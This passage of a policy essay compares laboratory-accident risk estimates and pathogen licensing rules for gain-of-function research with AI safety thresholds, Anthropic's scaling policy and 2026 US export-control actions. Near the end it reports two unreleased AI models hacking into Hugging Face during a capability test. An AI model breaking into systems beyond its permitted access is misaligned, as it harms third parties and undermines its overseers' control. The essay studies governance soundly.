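| Count by person, with ten people in his laboratory, instead of by laboratory | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time inside. |
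| Airtight cabinets, extra training and work in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary. |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | For many pathogens, the accident record already reflects vaccination. |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record already reflects prompt treatment too. |
| Less virus given off by vaccinated, treated workers | 100 | Five to eight is more realistic. |
| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 | No data support the figure, and someone has to notice the exposure. |
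| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to reveal the danger to people. |

The three round numbers in the middle column, one 10 and two 100s, together lower the estimate by a factor of 100,000, compared with only about 400 for all the other changes combined. Fouchier had reasons for the round numbers. For example, a quarantined worker might meet one person at home instead of the hundred or so an adult usually meets in five days. But he acknowledged that nobody knew how much the better equipment and training helped, and assumed a factor of at least ten.

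The absence of viral infections in the records is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a standard statistical rule by which zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%. That is not much lower than the 0.2% Fouchier was trying to correct.

Multiplying the safeguards' effects together also assumes that they fail independently. If nobody notices an infection, the worker gets no antiviral drugs and doesn't go into quarantine. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine could not reduce the overall risk by more than a factor of ten, however well it worked for the other nine. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that in three recent accidents at the CDC, staff had taken dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. Fouchier's precautions would not have protected the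 people who received that material.

Fouchier was right that a laboratory with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff should be safer than an average one, and his critics agreed that an assessment should give some credit for those precautions. The risk at his laboratory was probably well below their estimate, but his figure of 33 billion years isn't believable for anything that depends on people noticing their own mistakes.

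He also thought the projected death toll was unrealistic, because doctors miss mild H5N1 cases and because a ferret-adapted virus would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if ferret results were a poor guide to people, the case for the research would be weaker too. If only a quarter of the viruses made in such experiments were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three-quarters, but health officials who used the results to decide which wild viruses to worry about would pick the wrong ones at least three times out of four.

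### The Gryphon analysis

During the funding pause, NIH commissioned a larger study from Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy. According to CIDRAP News' *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the contract was worth $1.1 million and the report ran to 1,001 pages. The report covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits.

For accidents, Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described a chain much like Lipsitch and Inglesby's: an infection outside containment, an outbreak that escapes local control, and the resulting illness and death. His team modelled how equipment failures and human errors could combine to infect someone, then simulated how the infection would spread. It interviewed laboratory workers to find out, for instance, how often they did particular experiments. But the team compared each modified virus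 with its natural form instead of trying to calculate the total risk of the research. Its main findings were:

- A modified flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose more pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Any other combination of traits would pose less risk than the natural 1918 virus.
- For bird flu, better spread between people was the only change that raised the risk. It also raised the risk from SARS and MERS viruses, which in their natural form had a minimal chance of causing a global pandemic.
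- If someone secretly infected a member of the public even once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents, so security deserved as much attention as safety.
- Some research had benefits that no other approach could provide, such as faster-growing viruses for flu vaccines and animal models of coronavirus disease. Experiments that made animal flu viruses spread better helped officials assess pandemic risks, but other data helped more.

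The first finding is the closest anyone came to an official measure of how much risk is too much. It uses the 1918 virus as a ceiling because the government already allowed laboratories to study it. This benchmark is practical, but it assumes the government was right to accept the earlier risk, which nobody had calculated either.

Gryphon did attempt one absolute estimate. It knew of no accidental infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, so it assumed that three had gone unreported. With that guess, a laboratory accident would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used Gryphon's numbers to estimate the risk from bird flu viruses that spread through the air between mammals. He started with three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.15% a year for each laboratory. He multiplied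 this by 0.03, Gryphon's adjustment for the stricter safety of a SARS laboratory, and then by 0.4%, Gryphon's estimate of how often an infection would lead to a pandemic.

| Estimate | Infection, per laboratory-year | Wider spread after an infection | Both, per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 500 | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's numbers | 1 in 22,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 5.6 million |
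| Fouchier, for his own laboratory | Less than 1 in 1 million | 0.00025% to 0.003% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Klotz's result is a small probability, but he expected a pandemic to kill 90 million people, which makes the expected toll about 16 deaths per laboratory-year. He wrote that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers expected to kill that many. He also thought Gryphon's 0.4% might be 50 times too low, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak first. That correction alone would raise the expected toll to about 820 deaths per laboratory-year.

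### The advisory board's conclusion

The NSABB, which had helped design the Gryphon study, had to turn it into advice. In a draft dated May 6, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), its working group called the analysis thorough and generally well done but found the results hard to use. Even a tenfold increase in risk may not matter if the starting risk is tiny, while a small increase in a large risk may matter a great deal. The group also warned that comparing modified viruses with the 1918 strain could hide significant risks, because almost any virus seems mild by comparison.

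The benefits were also hard to weigh, because Gryphon had listed them without estimating how likely each was or how many lives it might save. The group therefore said that a proposed project's risks and benefits could not be compared directly. It considered several ways to decide under uncertainty, including choosing the option with the least bad worst case and maximising expected benefit. It still favoured weighing risks against benefits, but wrote that "a strict quantitative calculation is probably not possible".

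The NSABB defined the most worrying research in words, as work likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen, and proposed an extra review before such work was funded. It concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits did not justify the risks, but declined to list them. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*, the full board approved the draft unanimously on May 24 with a few minor edits. The P3CO reviewers then had to decide whether risks were "justified" without a numerical threshold.

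This was a reasonable response to the evidence, but the board could have required reviewers who could not calculate one reliable figure to give a range and the assumptions behind it. The working group did suggest that the government consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents, which would have improved the weakest input. A year later, two members of the Gryphon team were still asking for such groundwork in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017).

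### What a numerical limit would have done

Suppose the government had allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would exceed that limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while Klotz's would fall within it. If the limit had instead been one expected death per laboratory-year, both estimates would exceed it. Fouchier's would fall within either limit, even with the highest death toll in the debate. Because the estimates differ so much, the people who choose the inputs have more influence over the result than the people who set the limit.

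Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the highest one dominates. If an official is 99% sure that Fouchier is right and gives a 1% chance to the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, that 1% alone adds about 17 expected deaths per laboratory-year. To get below one expected death per laboratory-year, the official would have to be more than 99.9% sure of Fouchier's calculation, and nobody could reasonably be that sure of a calculation that includes three guessed round numbers.

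*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a 2026 study, notes that a low risk at one facility in one year becomes much higher across many facilities and years. It counts 14 laboratories working, as of 2017, on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten years of work in all 14 would carry a 1% to 13% chance of a pandemic. P3CO reviewers judged one project at a time, so each could look acceptable without anyone adding up the risks.

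Even so, writing down the numbers improved the debate. Lipsitch and Inglesby could object to each of Fouchier's factors because he had published them, and readers can now see that the dispute is largely about how often laboratories notice exposures. Two P3CO reviewers who disagreed about whether benefits "justified" risks had no such way to find out why they disagreed. An estimate can therefore be worth requiring even when it is too uncertain to determine whether work is approved. Where credible estimates of a pandemic risk fall on both sides of a limit, whoever wants to go ahead should bear the burden of proof.

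### The tests in AI frameworks

None of the biological thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025 was stated as a probability of catastrophe or a number of expected deaths. Companies instead judged whether their safeguards were good enough for a model that reached a threshold. The forum gave much the same reason as the NSABB for avoiding risk figures, which was that nobody can yet estimate them reliably.

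Some AI documents do quantify the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of that harm but gave no maximum probability. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which again leaves the probability to judgement.

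xAI's framework of August 2025 came closer to a numerical pass mark. It said that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This is easy to check, but it measures how often the model gives in, and the danger also depends on what the answers contain and how often someone can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

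Anthropic recommends that the whole industry test whether catastrophic harm has become significantly more likely. That test compares one risk with another, as Gryphon's analysis did, so the NSABB's objections apply to it. The Claude Opus 4 trial had the same weakness, because its ratio showed that the model helped people plan, but not how many would have succeeded in making a weapon with or without it.

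AI developers have even less accident data than virologists had, so whether they met a required maximum probability of harm would depend mostly on the assumptions they chose. They could still publish a range of estimates for each step between a model's answer and a mass-casualty attack, including how many people might try and how often safeguards would fail. Outsiders could then challenge the weakest estimate, as Lipsitch and Inglesby challenged Fouchier's assumptions about quarantine.

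## Whether other biological rules fit AI better, and where the comparison fails

The DURC policies, the P3CO Framework and the 2026 ban all work mainly as conditions on federal money, so they leave gaps in the oversight of private research. But the United States also licenses work with certain dangerous pathogens, whoever pays for it. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that AI regulators could borrow from this licensing system. If this is right, advocates of AI thresholds have spent too much time on the wrong biological precedent, and some complaints about P3CO matter less than they seem to.

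### The Federal Select Agent Program

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must normally register before possessing, using or transferring a listed pathogen or toxin. The list had more than 80 entries at the end of 2023. The CDC handles the agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service handles those that threaten farming. A laboratory registers for particular agents and has to apply again before adding another. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people who will work with the agents.

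A registered laboratory must have plans to prevent theft and accidental release, keep an inventory, and report any loss. Inspectors visit before registration, at each three-year renewal and at least once in between, often without warning. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the government can suspend or revoke its registration, which requires it to stop using the agents immediately. Violators can also face civil or criminal penalties. NIH, by contrast, relied on EcoHealth's own reports, though American inspectors could not have freely entered the Wuhan laboratory.

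Officials used these powers to suspend or revoke ten registrations from 2003 through 2016, in a programme that had about 300 registered institutions in 2016. Some experiments on listed agents also need separate permission, including certain work that could make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs. Between 2014 and 2021, the CDC received 113 requests about experiments that might need this permission. It decided that 20 did and refused eight. Only four departmental reviews took place under P3CO while it was active.

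Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably made the country safer, but their evidence is fairly thin. Suspensions and refusals show that officials enforce the rules, but don't measure how many accidents this prevented. The three experts they interviewed were all former CDC officials who had worked with the programme, so they may have been inclined to favour it.

The programme also failed to stop the US Army's Dugway facility from shipping anthrax above the permitted concentration. Dugway shipped it even though its own tests had detected the problem. An AI company could ignore its own tests in the same way, which is a good reason to have outsiders test its models as well.

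Registration also burdens researchers. One interviewee, a senior official at a high-containment laboratory, said a colleague was facing a year's wait to register. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers working with these agents said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. The evidence on whether the programme has held back useful research is mixed.

The programme's biggest weakness is that, like any list, it covers only what it names, although it does include a few specified kinds of engineering on listed agents. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether officials could replace the list with predictions based on a pathogen's genome. It concluded that predicting virulence reliably enough for regulation was decades away, and possibly more than a century. The committee also warned that any tool good enough to predict a dangerous pathogen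 would help someone design one. Biological AI models can already make some predictions of this kind, so the committee may have been too pessimistic about the timing, and its warning about design now looks even more justified.

In 2015 a federal committee suggested that the CDC explore a more risk-based approach, in which regulators judge each case instead of following a standard checklist. The programme had made little progress towards this by the end of 2023. The laboratory official thought that staff feared they lacked the expertise, and that the CDC feared liability. If an accident happens under a checklist, the CDC can say that the laboratory should have followed it. But if an inspector misjudged the risk, the CDC may share the blame. An AI regulator would have the same reason to prefer a checklist, even one that was no longer useful.

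### Canada's licences

Canada avoids most of the problem with lists by licensing a much wider range of work. Laboratories need a government licence for controlled activities with human pathogens and toxins, including storing, producing and importing them. A research laboratory must also submit a plan for controlling its risks, including those from dual-use research. If its staff do anything that could make a human pathogen more virulent or easier to spread, they must report it to the licence holder and the laboratory's biological safety officer.

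Canada still has lists, including a short one of pathogens with especially strict security rules. Only 0.2% of regulated work involved those pathogens, according to a 2018 article that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite. An unlisted modified virus gets less automatic attention than a listed one, but the laboratory still has to consider it in its plan.

The 2026 US policy is similarly broad, covering any biological agent that could do harm. But a laboratory that breaks the rules risks losing its federal funding in the US, rather than its permission to operate, as in Canada.

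It is hard to say how well the Canadian system works. Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge it mostly by its design, a favourable mention in a 2022 *Science* article and one interviewee's weak impression. They are more doubtful about Britain's rules, which require a risk assessment before anyone genetically modifies a pathogen but do not seem to cover other ways of making one more dangerous.

### What an AI licence could borrow

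Anderson-Samways and Acharya's first lesson is that a government can license research and development as well as the finished product. Most licensing systems apply when a company wants to sell or use something. The Select Agent Program starts earlier because a pathogen can escape or be stolen while scientists are still studying it. An advanced AI model can also leak before its release. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would require development licences only for the riskiest models, so that the rules don't burden everyone else or shield the largest companies from competition.

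They also think federal inspectors can learn to oversee a difficult technical field. Most of the programme's inspectors have relevant advanced degrees, and most laboratory staff GAO interviewed thought they had the right expertise. But one former inspector complained that some recruits "get five days of training" before starting work. An AI regulator would find recruitment harder because it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

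For the rules themselves, they recommend Canada's combination of checklists and case-by-case assessment. A checklist is clear and easy to apply, but a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass, so they suggest keeping some tests secret and changing them often. The programme has a similar problem, since a study of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced inspections uncovered more of the high-risk ones. Surprise visits would help less with AI, because a company that knows the test can train its model for it before any inspector arrives.

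Where nobody can assess the risk well enough, they suggest slowing or pausing development, or using several independent safeguards in case one fails.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that some of their recommendations were already popular among AI experts, and that the Select Agent Program is only an example of them. They also note that the programme began after a hoax and expanded after the attacks of 2001, so similarly strict rules for AI might not come until after a disaster.

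A more practical problem is deciding who needs a licence. The Select Agent Program can list anthrax, but an AI regulator can't list a model that nobody has trained yet, and the obvious substitute, a compute threshold, becomes outdated. Canada's approach probably fits better. A regulator could license the developer, require it to assess each new model under an approved plan, and withdraw the licence if it didn't. The regulator would still need a rule for which developers to include, but the rule could be fairly crude, because it would only determine who has to write a plan.

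### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Among biological rules, AI developers have borrowed most openly from the biosafety levels. These are four sets of laboratory precautions, from basic good practice at level 1 to maximum containment at level 4. The US government's handbook on them is advisory, but the Select Agent Program uses it to write checklists that inspectors can enforce.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) described its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels. Anthropic borrowed the idea that greater danger requires stricter precautions, and the aim of making risky work safer without prohibiting it. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic classified its own models at the time as ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially increased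 the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

Anthropic wrote the levels and would also decide which one each model needed, so it did not keep biosafety's separation between the people who write the rules and the people who follow them. A biosafety level covers only work inside a laboratory, but AI models are also offered to customers. Anthropic therefore gave each level two sets of measures, one for keeping the model secure and one for making it safe to use.

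Anthropic also noted that the highest biosafety levels are for dangerous pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for models that nobody had built. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined only levels up to ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model and to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

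Anthropic has abandoned most of that ladder for future models. In October 2024 it stopped using the levels to classify models and applied them only to safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each new level in advance, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It went furthest in its February 2026 rewrite, explaining that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected and that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels (Anthropic, 2026).

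The current policy, Version 3.4, still uses ASLs to describe existing protections. For future models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", and it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. Besides its biological thresholds, the policy has one for AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage and another for automated research. Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

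Anthropic has therefore moved from something like a checklist to something like Canada's risk assessments, which is sensible when the danger keeps changing. But its system still lacks the most important part of the biological model, an outside body that decides whether the assessment is adequate. In Canada, the laboratory submits its plan to a government that can refuse a licence. Anthropic mostly judges its own risk arguments, although it now publishes risk reports and requires outside review of some of them. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

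### Where pathogens and AI models differ

Even a regulator with the Select Agent Program's powers would find AI a different job. Some of the differences make it easier.

Private money makes AI thresholds harder to enforce, though not much harder to write, because a regulator can't withhold a grant from a privately funded company. It needs legal authority, and the Select Agent Program shows that Congress can provide it. Only a small number of companies train the most advanced models, so an AI regulator would have far fewer organisations to inspect than the 276 in one recent count of the programme. But those companies have much more money for lawyers and lobbyists than a university microbiology department does.

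**Physical containment and copyable weights.** An inspector can check for missing vials by counting those in a freezer, but this kind of check doesn't work for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief can copy them without removing the original. Anthropic cites an assessment by the research organisation RAND that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Once the weights have been stolen or published, a threshold is almost impossible to enforce.

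Enforcement is easier than in biology while the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers. The developer can block a user, improve a filter after release or withdraw the model, but nobody has comparable control over a virus that is already spreading. Regulators could therefore set a stricter threshold for publishing a model's weights than for offering the same model as an online service.

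Thresholds for AI models are harder to set than limits on single experiments because a frontier model has many uses. A reviewer has to test it for many dangers at once, and a mistaken ban would block its help with software, medicine and everything else it does, whereas refusing an experiment loses only what that experiment would have found.

AI developers can restrict part of what a model does, an option that virologists don't have. Anthropic's filters on biological requests are an example, and they resemble the select agent rule that a laboratory may work only with the agents it has registered for. A threshold that triggers this kind of restriction is easier to accept, and therefore to enforce, than one that bans the whole model.

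**Forecasts and tests.** AI thresholds should be easier to set than P3CO's because evaluators usually have a finished model to test, but the results can still leave the risk unclear. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic has supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but its results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

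Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent problems during training. Developers can test partly trained models, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023. But a regulator deciding before training begins would have to forecast what the model will be able to do. Anderson-Samways and Acharya warn that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, so forecasting is at least as hard for AI as it is in virology.

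AI companies race one another in a way that virologists don't, and governments, which see AI as a source of national power, compete over it too. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how each of them does it.

Competition makes thresholds harder to set and enforce, as Anthropic's current policy shows. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly in the lead and can't yet make a strong case for safety. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if all those with comparable models have strong ones. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the company would be making that decision when it would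 have the most to lose by stopping.

Competition between states is a harder problem, because no national licence can settle it. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons in international agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, and discussed the importance of verification and enforcement. Biology is a poor model for verification, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. People designing an AI treaty would learn more about inspections from the nuclear and chemical agreements.

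### Stopping a release without a grant

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could hold back an AI model without funding the developer or passing a licensing law. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to their models. This access can last up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners.

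The order has its own capability threshold. Officials are to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a system a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

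Within days the government used a mandatory power anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality.

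On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration but without a formal order, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default" but thought it the best way to get wider access approved. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, since it had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market.

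Two think tanks with quite different politics reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". These events also weaken the argument that the pathogen rules are irrelevant to AI because AI companies don't need grants. The government can pressure them in other ways, and it can act within days.

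Export controls are a clumsy substitute for a threshold, though. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they don't naturally apply to a dangerous American user or to an accident inside an AI company. They stopped Anthropic from offering its models, but there is no sign that they stopped it from training new ones. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Congress has given the Select Agent Program that kind of authority.

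The new arrangements also share P3CO's fault of secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it was still withholding the details in November. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already criticized "case-by-case interventions without clear rules" in June. Anderson-Samways and Acharya gave a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it doesn't apply to the procedure. A laboratory can read the select agent rules before it applies, and an AI developer should likewise be able to find out what happens when its model exceeds the threshold, how long a restriction lasts and how to challenge it.

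RANE warned that limits on releases and exports could also slow American innovation and let Chinese companies win customers abroad.

### Borelli's warning

Joe Borelli, a political consultant and former Republican leader on the New York City Council, applied the pathogen precedent to AI in an August 2026 Washington Examiner column, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*. He argued that the government had funded gain-of-function research without adequate safeguards and should now ask the same questions about AI. He pointed to AI "lab leaks", including a July incident in which two unreleased OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities.

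Borelli supports the ban on funding gain-of-function research but rejects "that same extreme approach" for AI. He wants American companies to continue what he calls the responsible AI buildout, with mandatory reporting of adverse incidents. He would also extend the June order to models that companies use only internally, and he thinks the government may eventually need a way to control the pace of development. He compares this to setting speed limits and installing brakes.

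Borelli's column treats COVID-19 as the result of gain-of-function research, which remains disputed, but his proposals don't depend on that. They are closer to the Select Agent Program than to the funding ban. The program already requires laboratories to report losses and releases, and it covers work that stays inside the laboratory. Incident reporting is the easiest proposal to adopt, and California already requires it of the largest developers. Pacing AI development is harder. Borelli thinks it would be futile unless China slowed down too, and he wants Trump to raise the subject with Xi Jinping, but he doesn't say which AI abilities should lead either country to slow down.
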